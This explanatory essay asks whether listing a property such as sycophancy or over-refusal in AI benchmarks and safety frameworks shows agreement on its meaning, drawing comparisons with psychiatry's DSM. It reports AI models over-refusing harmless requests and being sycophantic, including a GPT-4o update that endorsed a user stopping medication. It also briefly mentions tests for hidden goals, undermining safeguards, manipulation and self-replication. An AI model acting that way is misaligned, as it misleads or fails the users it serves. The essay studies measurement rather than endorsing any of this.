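# Does a property's place in AI benchmarks and safety frameworks show agreement on what the property is?

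## What a listing is, and what there is to agree on

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. Many of the tests concern ability, such as skill at programming or mathematics. Others concern conduct, such as whether the model deceives people, treats some groups worse than others, or flatters its users. Governments, standards bodies and the companies themselves also write policies that list the risks a developer has to assess. The tests and the policies use many of the same words, such as "deception", "bias", "sycophancy" and "loss of control".

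One might infer from a property's inclusion in benchmark suites and safety frameworks that the field agrees on what the property is. Psychiatrists have argued for decades over the same inference from the manual in which their profession lists mental disorders, and much of the evidence on whether it holds comes from their experience.

A *benchmark* is a dataset of questions or tasks together with a rule for scoring the answers. A *benchmark suite* is a set of benchmarks that somebody runs together and reports under named properties, much as a school gives several exams and reports one mark for reading and another for arithmetic. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer, standards body or government names the risks or properties to assess and sets out what follows from the result. Similarly, a fire code requires an inspector to check a hall's exits and forbids the hall to open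 if one is blocked.

A *construct* is a property, such as shyness, that people infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. An *operational definition* states which observations count as a case of the construct. For example, a psychologist might count as shy anyone who speaks to fewer than three strangers in an hour at a party. Any two observers could apply that rule, but it would also count a guest who was only tired as shy.

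A property has a *listing* when it appears as a test, checklist item or category in a benchmark suite, safety framework or diagnostic manual.

### The case for trusting a list

When several organisations list the same property, the simplest explanation seems to be that they share an understanding of what it is. The people who write these lists know the subject, and colleagues and outsiders review their work. Rival organisations then adopt the same entries, even though they compete for customers and have good reason to point out each other's mistakes. If the experts had no common idea of what an entry referred to, a reviewer would probably object or a competitor would leave it out.

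Convergence of this kind does exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports assessments of chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such documents closely, covers the equivalent card from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), under headings that include biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement. The two companies plainly worry about many of the same things. Outside bodies use some of these categories too. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and three outside firms tried to break the model's cyber safeguards, although Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

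A listing is evidence of agreement, but not necessarily of agreement on *what the property is*. A competitor can adopt an entry just because it thinks something under that name should be tested.

### Four kinds of agreement

"Consensus" can mean at least four things here. *Agreement on concern* means people agree that something under this name deserves attention. *Agreement on definition* means they would accept the same statement of what the property is. *Agreement on cases* means they sort the same examples the same way. *Agreement on explanation* means they accept the same account of what produces the property and what follows from it.

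A school's teachers could all be concerned about disruptiveness, and vote unanimously to add a box for it to the report form, without agreeing on what the word means. If the head asked each of them to define it, one might write "talks over other people", another "stops others working", and a third "won't do as told".

After a long meeting, the staff agree that "disruptive" means "stops others working", but they still disagree about which pupils are disruptive. When they watch a video of a lesson and tick the disruptive pupils, half of them tick a boy who hums all through a test. They also split over a girl who asks so many good questions that the class never reaches the exercise.

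The head brings in a trainer, who goes through clips with the teachers until they all tick the same names, but they still disagree about why those pupils behave as they do. One teacher blames boredom and wants to give them harder work. Another blames lack of sleep and wants to ring the parents. A third doubts that the boy and the girl have anything in common apart from the tick.

The stages can come in a different order. The teachers might well have picked out the same six pupils on the first day without an agreed definition, just as people often agree on which remarks are sarcastic without defining sarcasm. But the box on the report form looked the same throughout, so a parent who saw only the form could not tell how much the staff agreed on.

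Anthropic's card shows that even the company that defined a threshold can find it hard to tell whether a model meets it. A model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This is fairly specific for a definition of its kind. Yet Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a given model passes, and it treats Opus 5 as having the capability out of caution. If Anthropic finds its own threshold hard to apply, a second company using the same definition might reasonably decide the other way.

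### Reliability and validity

Researchers who measure constructs assess a measurement's reliability and validity separately. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that the measurement measures the named construct.

Graders can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong property. Suppose two graders read 200 answers from a chatbot, with instructions to mark an answer as sycophantic whenever it compliments the user. They work separately and mark exactly the same answers, so reliability is perfect. But they have marked an answer that opens with "good question" and then corrects the user's mistake, and they have not marked one that confirms a wrong sum without a compliment. They have measured compliments, and nobody could discover this from the marks alone, even with more graders.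 That would take other evidence, such as whether the marked answers leave users with more false beliefs than the unmarked ones do.

Poor reliability does count against validity. If two graders disagree on whether an answer is sycophantic, either at least one of them is wrong or the question, as they understand it, has no answer. This is why people who build tests tend to work on reliability first. Reliability is also easier to quantify than validity, and a high figure helps promote the test.

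### Psychiatry's list

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's reference work for naming and diagnosing mental disorders. Many American hospitals and insurers require a DSM diagnosis for every patient, and researchers use its categories to choose whom to study. The World Health Organization publishes a rival classification, the ICD, which is more widely used outside the United States. The first edition of the DSM came out in 1952, with 106 disorders in 130 pages. Before publication, the association's committee sent a draft to about a tenth of the members. Of those, 46% replied, and 93% of the replies were in favour, so roughly 4% of the membership had recorded their approval. Further editions followed in 1968, 1980, 1994 and 2013, with smaller revisions in between, and the current text dates from 2022.

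The 1980 edition, DSM-III, matters most here. The two earlier editions drew on psychodynamic theory, which descends from Freud, and treated many symptoms as expressions of inner conflict without specifying them in detail. Clinicians who used them often diagnosed the same patient differently. In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss reviewed studies of eighteen diagnostic categories and judged reliability satisfactory for only three. Spitzer then chaired the task force for DSM-III, which gave each disorder an explicit list of criteria that left out hypothetical causes. A Freudian and a brain researcher could now make the same diagnosis while disagreeing about what caused the disorder. In the terms above, the task force sought agreement on definition and on cases, and set aside agreement on explanation.

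*Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) recounts that the task force regarded validation as a later step and hoped it would follow once reliability had improved. A 1970 article by Eli Robins and Samuel Guze had already proposed a rough way to validate a diagnosis, by testing whether it runs in families, takes a characteristic course, responds predictably to treatment and shows up in laboratory tests. Validity has mostly not followed, though researchers now widely credit the manual with better reliability. Field trials for the 2013 edition still gave low reliability figures for some common disorders.

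In this debate, "validity" means *diagnostic validity*, which is narrower than the sense above. It is the accuracy with which a category picks out patients who share the same condition. Major depressive disorder shows the difficulty. The current criteria require at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. This is a usable operational definition, but it covers many different combinations of symptoms. Of the 256 ways to have five or more of the nine, 29 lack both low mood and loss of interest, which leaves the 227 symptom profiles that Montero-Espinoza cites from an earlier count by Fried and Nesse. Two patients with the same diagnosis can have as little as one symptom in common. (Montero-Espinoza puts the minimum at two, which assumes that a patient needs both core symptoms, but that would leave only 99 profiles.) Even if two clinicians agreed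 on the diagnosis of every one of these patients, their agreement would not be evidence that the patients all have the same condition.

### Sycophancy and over-refusal

*Sycophancy* and *over-refusal*, two properties from AI testing, are useful running examples because the first looks hard to define and the second looks easy. A working description of sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request.

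Anthropic lists both. The Opus 5 card reports over-refusal as a test score. The company gives the model prompts on sensitive subjects that are appropriate to answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports the share that the model declines. Opus 5 declined 0.09% through the programming interface, where the model runs without added instructions, and 0.47% on the company's consumer site. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Opus 5.5, again described over-refusal of benign requests as rare.

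The Opus 5 card puts sycophancy under alignment, the question of whether a model's aims and conduct are what its makers intended, whereas it puts over-refusal under safeguards and harmlessness. "Sycophancy toward users" is in a list of worrying behaviours that Anthropic examined the model for, along with hidden goals, attempts to manipulate users' beliefs and willingness to undermine safeguards. The summary of the Claude Sonnet 5 card also covers both properties, reporting that sycophancy had improved markedly since the previous version and that over-refusal had risen on a set of cyber-related programming tasks. Both properties are listed in a suite of evaluations, but neither is a catastrophic-risk threshold like CB-1, and nothing in the Opus 5 card ties a particular score on either to a decision about release.

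An over-refusal score depends on which prompts someone has decided are benign, and that decision can change. With Opus 5, Anthropic began to let all users ask for help finding vulnerabilities in source code, a kind of request that the filters on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had blocked. The filters are separate software, so a block by them is not strictly a refusal by the model, but a block or a refusal that was correct under the old policy is excessive under the new one.

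With sycophancy, even the definition is in doubt, because researchers have used the word for several different behaviours. Anthropic reports that when users pressed Opus 5 to accept claims it could identify as incorrect, it gave in more often than two of the company's other recent models and less often than the rest. Many readers would call that sycophancy, but Anthropic presents the finding alongside its results on factual errors and doesn't use the word.

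There is little doubt that companies are concerned about sycophancy. According to *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report from Infobae, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after users shared examples of it praising whatever they wrote; one person said it had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as those from the thumbs-up button. In October 2026 the company altered another model, GPT-6 Luna, partly to make it less flattering. It published detailed scores for the new version on health questions, but a specialist site cited by Infobae pointed out that its note on the change included no sample conversations and no comparative results for flattery. Two rival companies therefore treat sycophancy as a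 fault worth correcting, but their shared concern is poor evidence that they would call the same answers sycophantic.

### The order of the checks

A reader can first check how such an entry got onto the list, because an entry copied from another list adds little evidence. The next check is whether lists that use the same name define it alike. The reader can then look at the cases, and at any figures on whether raters sort the same examples in the same way. The raters may be people or, increasingly, other language models; in the audit that supplies much of Anthropic's alignment evidence, one model probes the model under test in about 3,200 sessions and a second model scores its behaviour. After that, the reader can check whether separate tests of the same name produce the same results on the same models. The last question is whether a theory supports the label, which is where psychiatry's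 disputes have been longest. The date of the evidence matters at every step, because people learn a word from the lists that contain it, and a listing may therefore have produced the agreement that researchers find years later.

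## How a property gets onto a list

The school could have acquired its "disruptive" box in several ways. The staff might have spent a term arguing over the wording, the head might have copied the form from a neighbouring school, or an inspector might have demanded such a box after a fight in the corridor. Only the first would have involved asking the teachers what the word meant. So the first check on a listing is to find out who added the property and what they had to agree on to do it.

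Entries arrive by at least six routes, and often by more than one.

| Route | What it takes | Agreement it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Committee judgement | A small group settles on a text | Agreement on definition among the members, and on cases if they asked for figures |
| Vote | A majority prefers one outcome | Agreement on concern; voters may have different reasons |
| Survey of papers | Enough researchers have published under the name | Agreement on concern |
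| Reuse of a dataset | Somebody has already built a test | Often only that the test was available |
| Reaction to an incident | Something has gone wrong in public | Agreement on concern |
| Legal duty | A legislature or regulator requires it | Agreement on concern among the drafters; those who comply may have no view |

None of these routes requires agreement on explanation, which the DSM-III task force deliberately set aside.

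### How a diagnosis enters the DSM

The DSM has a demanding procedure for admitting diagnoses, so it gives a good idea of how much listing by committee can show. *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, by the philosopher Antonio Rodríguez Puente (2026), traces how the procedure developed. Until about 2010, the committees relied mainly on their members' clinical experience, with some help from literature reviews. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, who had sat on several of them, called this "scientifically assisted consensus". In 2010 the president of the American Psychiatric Association asked him to chair a new committee that would review the scientific case for each proposed change to the fifth edition.

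Since that edition came out in 2013, people have been able to submit proposals to the association whenever new evidence appears, and a steering committee reviews them. The association's guide lists eleven kinds of evidence, which psychiatrists call validators, expanding on the tests that Robins and Guze proposed in 1970. A proposal must also cover possible harms from the change, arguments against it, and evidence on reliability and clinical usefulness. An approved entry therefore shows more than concern, because somebody had to write a definition and produce evidence on whether clinicians could apply it consistently.

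Rodríguez Puente borrows the term *decision point* from the philosopher Matthew Brown for a moment in an inquiry when the evidence allows more than one reasonable option and somebody has to pick. One of his examples, from Kendler, concerns two ways to divide schizophrenia into subtypes. The first was more reliable and did better when researchers followed patients up. The second gave diagnoses that were more stable over the long term and subtypes that ran more strongly in families. A hospital that wants its doctors to agree with one another has reason to want the first in the diagnostic manual, and a geneticist has reason to want the second, even if both accept every study.

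The guide gives six of the eleven validators high priority but doesn't explain the choice. These priorities might sometimes break a tie, but they probably would not have done so here, because there is high-priority evidence on both sides.

A committee must also decide how much evidence is enough. Kendler and the philosopher Miriam Solomon argued in 2021 that no study can settle this. A committee that worries about patients going without treatment might reasonably accept weaker evidence than one that worries about healthy people receiving a diagnosis.

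Rodríguez Puente thinks such value judgements are legitimate, and that the process could never reach a conclusion without them. He is more critical of how the manual came to keep its separate categories. Doctors treat some conditions, such as high blood pressure, as a matter of degree, and many researchers think mental disorders are similar. When work groups for the fourth and fifth editions considered scales for personality disorders, worries about the cost of the change and resistance from clinicians were central to the decision to reject them. Hospitals, insurers and researchers had all built their systems around the categories. Rodríguez Puente suspects that practical convenience took the place of evidence, though he accepts that there may not yet be enough evidence for scales. Either way, a reader could not infer from these entries that the experts believed personality disorders come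 in separate kinds, since those who proposed the scales presumably didn't believe this.

Each entry records a choice as well as a finding, so another committee with the same evidence could have written a different entry, though this doesn't mean the entries are arbitrary.

### The vote on homosexuality

The DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from its first edition in 1952 until December 1973, when the American Psychiatric Association's board of trustees voted to remove it. Gay activists had been protesting at the association's meetings since 1970. Robert Spitzer, who later chaired the DSM-III task force, had argued that a mental disorder should involve distress or a general impairment in functioning, and that homosexuality need not involve either. Psychiatrists who opposed the removal, many of them psychoanalysts, then petitioned for a vote of the members. About 10,000 members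 voted in April 1974, with some 58% upholding the board's decision and more than a third opposing it.

Critics of the manual often bring this up. Khoury, Langer and Pagnini (2014), in their critical review *The DSM*, use the old diagnosis to illustrate how conceptions of normality differ between cultures, and they call the manual's cut-offs between normal and pathological arbitrary. Some go further and argue that if a vote can abolish a disorder, the disorder never had much basis in science.

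Defenders reply that a profession can vote on a classification that is well supported by facts. Astronomers voted in 2006 to stop counting Pluto as a planet, although the facts about its orbit were not in doubt. On this view, the board corrected a mistake that psychiatrists had made partly because most of the homosexual people they met were patients. The protests might have led the board to consider the question when it did without being the reason for its answer.

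The result doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Members had to support or oppose the board's decision, and they could do either for many reasons. One psychiatrist might have voted to uphold it because the research had convinced her, another because the label was hurting people, and a third because he disliked the idea of settling a diagnosis by referendum. The 58% majority therefore didn't necessarily share a view of what a mental disorder is.

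It does say something about the listing that came before. For twenty-one years the entry had looked as official as any other in the manual, yet four months after its removal most of the members who voted were content to see it go. Somebody who had held up the manual in 1972 as proof that psychiatrists agreed on the matter would probably have been badly wrong. (The vote is not an exact guide to opinion in 1972, since some members may have changed their minds during the dispute.)

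The two sides also largely agreed on which people were homosexual, but disagreed about whether homosexuality belonged on a list of disorders. A property can therefore be removed from a list even when everyone means the same thing by the word.

### Where entries in AI lists come from

HELM is a benchmark suite that researchers at Stanford University released in 2022. To decide what to measure, they went through the main AI conferences and listed the properties each research community studied. They then dropped those that an outsider could not test without more access to a model or more knowledge of how people would use it. That left seven, including accuracy, fairness, bias and toxicity. This is a sensible way to find out what researchers care about, but a property can get onto the list because enough people study it, even if they mean different things by it.

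For toxicity, HELM then reused an existing test. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete, and an automated service called Perspective scores the completions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this pairing became the accepted standard for toxicity despite known biases and conceptual problems. Suites that use it will almost always classify a given completion the same way, because the same software makes every decision. The results would look the same whether a suite's makers had compared several notions of toxicity and preferred this one or had just needed a scorer that worked. Perspective is due to close, so these suites will need another scorer, and their results may no longer match.

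Safety frameworks mostly come from committees inside companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually open about its admission rules. In the version of April 2025, a capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures at every major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
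- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: there is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches that scale.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale or for that cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or cannot feasibly stop it.

Four of OpenAI's five criteria concern how bad the risk is and whether AI adds to it. Only the second comes close to requiring a definition, and only from OpenAI. Another company could accept all five and list the same category, but test for something else.

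OpenAI defines each Tracked Category and sets thresholds for it, so the committee route produces definitions here, as it does in psychiatry. But defining a category can also show that an old label covered several things. In 2025 OpenAI divided the previous framework's Model Autonomy category into a model's ability to speed up AI research, its ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, and its ability to survive and copy itself. OpenAI explained that these were distinct and that the tests for the first differed from those for the other two. The single entry could not by itself show agreement about what "autonomy" was, because people might have had any of the three abilities in mind.

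The same revision moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to a lower tier, "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way. The company's reasons were that building a weapon takes scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The move is not evidence of new disagreement within OpenAI about what a nuclear weapon is.

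### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is harder to interpret. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still named it among the framework's categories, in a statement on its voluntary commitments for an AI summit in Paris. Two months later the company removed it and did not keep it even as a Research Category. In September, by contrast, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), announced a new "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation. Its framework uses that term for a threshold of severe risk.

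In between, in July, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess under the code. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and weapons of mass destruction.

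This could be a disagreement about what the property is, how much harm it can do, or who should deal with it. OpenAI's explanation points mainly to the last two. The company wrote that many problems around persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that the risks did not fit its criteria, given its definition of severe harm. It did not go through the five criteria one by one or claim that persuasion was too vague to test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to cover the risk through its terms of service, with limits on the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release.

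In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself. Similar considerations seem to have led OpenAI to drop persuasion from its framework. OpenAI concluded that the risk belonged in another policy, while Google DeepMind kept it in the framework with lighter precautions. The companies also seem to disagree about severity, because Google DeepMind thinks manipulation could cause harm on a severe scale.

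OpenAI and Google both signed the EU code. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation, although it had already removed persuasion from its own framework. This suggests that the company removed persuasion because it thought the matter belonged in a different document, rather than because it thought the category made no sense.

Not all of the reasons given were convincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to provide much of the answer to persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track the capability. He wanted it back at least as a Research Category. His complaint was also about responsibility, and he didn't accuse OpenAI of misunderstanding the word "persuasion".

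The two companies may also disagree about the property itself. OpenAI's first framework used the name "persuasion" and Google DeepMind's uses "harmful manipulation", although Axios, in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), introduced the Google category as one for "persuasiveness". OpenAI's top threshold was about the strength of persuasion, and a model would reach it if its content could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in "identified high stakes contexts", in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm.

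Suppose a chatbot talks thousands of voters out of a false belief about a new tax by going through the figures with them. It has been highly persuasive in a high-stakes setting, but most people would hesitate to call this harmful manipulation. They would readily use that term for a second chatbot that persuaded just as many voters with invented figures. A test that recorded only how many voters changed their minds would give both chatbots the same score.

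Google DeepMind's later research partly addresses this. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups that talked to a model. The model had explicit instructions to steer participants in only one of those two groups. The researchers then measured attitudes and behaviour again. They assessed both efficacy (whether the manipulation worked) and propensity (how inclined the model was to attempt it). These measures would distinguish a weak manipulator that tries constantly from a strong one that rarely tries, whereas a threshold for persuasive strength would detect only the strong one.

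But these differences in definition don't explain why OpenAI removed its entry and the other company added one. If the definition had been the problem, OpenAI could have rewritten it, as it did with Model Autonomy. The two decisions differ mostly over severity and responsibility, so they are weak evidence that the companies disagree about what manipulation is.

The Google entry doesn't prove that the definition is settled either. In the April 2026 version, the company still labels the threshold "exploratory", describes the research as nascent, and warns that it may change the threshold substantially.

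The EU code may well produce more entries like this. Companies that sign it have to define their own measurable tiers for each of the four risks. "Harmful manipulation" could soon appear in a dozen frameworks because the code requires it, with a different threshold in each.

### Who decides

A very small group can put a property on a list. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the framework's categories and recommends changes. The company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI could remove persuasion from the list without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The psychiatrists who opposed the 1973 decision, by contrast, could force a referendum.

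Even so, a single person can have a lot of influence over the DSM. Kendler published his list of validators in 1980, helped write the 2009 guidelines that adopted an expanded version of it, and then chaired the committee that applied them. Rodríguez Puente thinks his position plausibly helped his approach prevail. The psychologist Paul Meehl's rival method, which searched for clusters in the data without assuming any categories beforehand, never caught on with the committees. Money may matter too. Khoury and colleagues put the association's income from the manual at five to six million dollars a year, almost a tenth of its revenue. That income gives the association a reason to keep publishing editions, but we can't tell from it which disorders would go into them.

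Branford and Kraft argue that well-funded AI laboratories increasingly collect the rewards of benchmarking and so gain influence over what the field counts as progress. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI, and both kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced a model with a striking score on it. The case shows that a developer can fund a test later used to score its own models. It isn't direct evidence about properties like sycophancy, because people mostly agree on what a right answer is in mathematics. Branford and Kraft also cite an earlier analysis by Kraft and others of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones and that several had too many questions about men and Western places. Test makers with similar backgrounds may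 agree with one another more than the wider field does.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Branford and Kraft stress that the harms they describe can come from ordinary choices that each person could defend. A researcher who reuses a well-known toxicity test saves months of work and makes her results comparable with everyone else's. If fifty researchers do the same, toxicity appears on fifty lists, but only the group that created the test has decided what toxicity is.

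### Counting lists that copy each other

An invented example shows how much copying matters. Suppose that you initially think there is a 30% chance that the field shares a definition of some property. If it does, the chance that a given framework lists the property is 0.8. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.6, which is still high because a company may list anything that worries people. You now see one framework that lists it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a shared definition becomes

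(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36.

The listing is weak evidence of a shared definition. If five frameworks list the property and each company decided independently, the chance of all five listings is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 if the definition is shared and 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 if it isn't. The probability of a shared definition then rises to about 0.64. It would take fourteen independent listings to pass 0.95.

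If four of the five companies copied the entry from the fifth, the probability is still 0.36, because the copies would have appeared whether or not anyone shared a definition. If the five lists come from two independent decisions, the probability is 0.43.

AI developers' safety frameworks are only partly independent of one another, so they represent a good deal fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with a published framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. In May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third large developer to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk. Google DeepMind cites the work of METR, Anthropic and OpenAI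 among the influences on its current version. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria, and that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

However, a company can read a rival's list without copying it. Most of these acknowledgements concern the general design of a framework, and a company that considers an entry and keeps it has exercised some judgement. The split over persuasion shows that the companies don't adopt each other's categories automatically. Listings that follow from a legal duty are weaker evidence of agreement. If ten companies list harmful manipulation because they signed the EU code, their listings should count as roughly one decision, made by the code's drafters.

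Dates, footnotes and wording can often help a reader tell whether an entry was copied. An entry that appears soon after a rival's, cites it and repeats an unusual phrase from it is probably a copy. An entry with its own definition and reasons is more likely to be independent, but its definition may differ from the rival's.

One strong piece of evidence can also count for more than several listings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company tests a rival's definition on its own examples and then adopts it word for word. If this would happen half the time when the field shares a definition and a tenth of the time when it doesn't, it raises the probability of a shared definition from 0.30 to 0.68, slightly more than all five independent listings did.

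## Whether lists that use the same word mean the same thing

Two companies can independently put "sycophancy" on a list and still mean different behaviours by it. So the next check is to compare their definitions. Readers who already know a word tend to assume their own meaning for it and not check how each list defines it.

### Comparing two definitions

The reader first copies out each definition and any scoring rule, since researchers sometimes define one thing and measure another, and then splits each definition into components. For an AI property, it usually helps to ask whose behaviour counts, towards whom, how much of it is required, whether it has to be intentional, and whether it has to result in anything false. The *overlap* between two definitions, known in statistics as the Jaccard index, is the number of components they share divided by the number of different components in the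 two together.

Suppose one school counts pupils as disruptive if they stop others working and do so at least once a week. Another counts them as disruptive if they stop others working, ignore instructions and mean to cause trouble. The definitions contain four different components and share one, so their overlap is 1/4. Identical definitions would score 1, and definitions with nothing in common would score 0.

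The figure is only a rough guide. It depends on how finely the reader splits the definitions, and it gives every component equal weight. It also doesn't reflect whether the components are joined by "and" or by "or". A school that requires all three of its conditions can pick out far fewer pupils than one that accepts any of them. So it helps to look for an example that meets one definition and fails the other. If nobody can think of a plausible one, the difference in wording probably doesn't matter much.

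*The 52 Symptoms of Major Depression* (Fried, 2017) made the same kind of comparison for seven scales that researchers commonly use to measure how depressed people are. The scales covered 52 different symptoms, and their average overlap was 0.36. About 40% of the symptoms appeared in only one scale, and 12% appeared in all seven. The scales differed this much even though the DSM had by then given explicit criteria for depression for 37 years. Some of the variation may be deliberate, since some scales are meant for diagnosed patients and others for surveys of the general public. But two researchers who both report "depression scores" may be measuring rather different symptoms.

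### How many benchmarks have an agreed definition

The broadest evidence on AI benchmarks comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 of them. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then removed papers that didn't seem to introduce a suitable benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded, among other things, whether the paper defined the property it tested and whether that property had a widely agreed or contested definition.

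Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they measured. The reviewers judged 52.2% of these definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks came with a definition that the reviewers thought the field accepted. Benchmarks for alignment, the group closest to properties like sycophancy, often had contested definitions, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. 61.2% of the papers also described the property as a composite of several parts, so people can also disagree about which parts belong.

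The 41% is a soft number, however. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524 on a version of *kappa*, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On this measure 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce, so 0.524 is moderate. On the two questions that matter here the reviewers did worse. They agreed on whether a paper defined its property only 53.7% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the corrected figure is (0.537 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.07. On whether the definition was contested, it was 0.317. (Experts who were studying whether benchmarks define their terms could hardly agree on what counts as a definition.)

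Errors like these may not cancel out, so the true share could be well above or below 41%. In the appendix's counts that include properties without a definition, contested properties outnumber agreed ones by 225 to 203. The review is good evidence that agreed definitions are far from universal, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

The reviewers also judged each property separately and did not compare one paper's definition with another's. They covered only academic conference papers through 2024, so they left out tests that companies release without formal peer review. Somebody still has to compare the definitions of any property that appears in a current system card.

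### Rival definitions of sycophancy

In ordinary English, sycophancy has a fairly clear meaning. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects entries from five popular dictionaries. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition has four parts: someone praises another person, that person is powerful or rich, the praise is insincere, and the usual aim is to gain an advantage.

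AI researchers have mostly dropped all four components of the dictionary definition. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, a definition that Rehani and colleagues describe as popular in the field. It doesn't require a powerful user, praise, or evidence of a motive. It has three components (the user believes something, the answer matches that belief, and the answer is less truthful as a result), and its overlap with the dictionary definition is 0/7. A generous reading that treats insincerity and untruth as the same component would raise the overlap to 1/6.

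A technical term can safely depart from ordinary usage if everyone departs in the same direction. In physics, a person who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and this causes little trouble because physicists all use the word that way. AI researchers have not settled on one meaning of "sycophancy". Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways to measure it:

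- The researcher describes the user to the model and checks whether its answers shift to suit.
- The researcher asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer.
- The researcher puts misleading terms into the question.
- The researcher shows the model an image along with a false statement about it.
- A second model labels the answers.

Batzner and colleagues conclude that each approach captures sycophancy differently, although the researchers share a concern that training may lead models to put approval ahead of accuracy. One pair of researchers renamed what they were measuring from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 versions of the same paper.

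Some later definitions don't require a factual error. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *ELEPHANT* (2025), introduced *social sycophancy*, which means excessively preserving a user's positive self-image. They measured it through five behaviours: validating the user's feelings, endorsing whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations, and accepting the user's framing. This definition lets researchers study conversations with no right answer, such as advice about a relationship.

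Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, point out that behaviour of this kind can be appropriate. They call it sycophancy only if the user expresses or implies a belief, preference or self-image, the model's answer shifts towards it, and the shift reduces *epistemic integrity*. Epistemic integrity means staying grounded in truth and evidence, and correcting the user where appropriate. A model can fall short of this without asserting anything false, for example by leaving out a caveat that the user needed.

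Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, question a different assumption. Researchers often count it as sycophancy when a model changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion, but an opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. If a researcher adds that an unnamed observer expects a deal, the estimate rises to 62%. If she adds instead that the user expects one, it rises to 70%. A test that counted any shift would record 20 points of sycophancy, whereas Atwell and colleagues would count only the extra 8. (They suspect that even the observer's opinion may hint at what the user thinks, so the 8 could be an underestimate.)

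| Definition | What sets it off | What the model does | What makes it a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Dictionary (for people) | Someone is powerful or rich | Praises them | The praise is insincere and usually self-serving |
| Sharma and colleagues | The user believes something | Matches the belief | Truth suffers |
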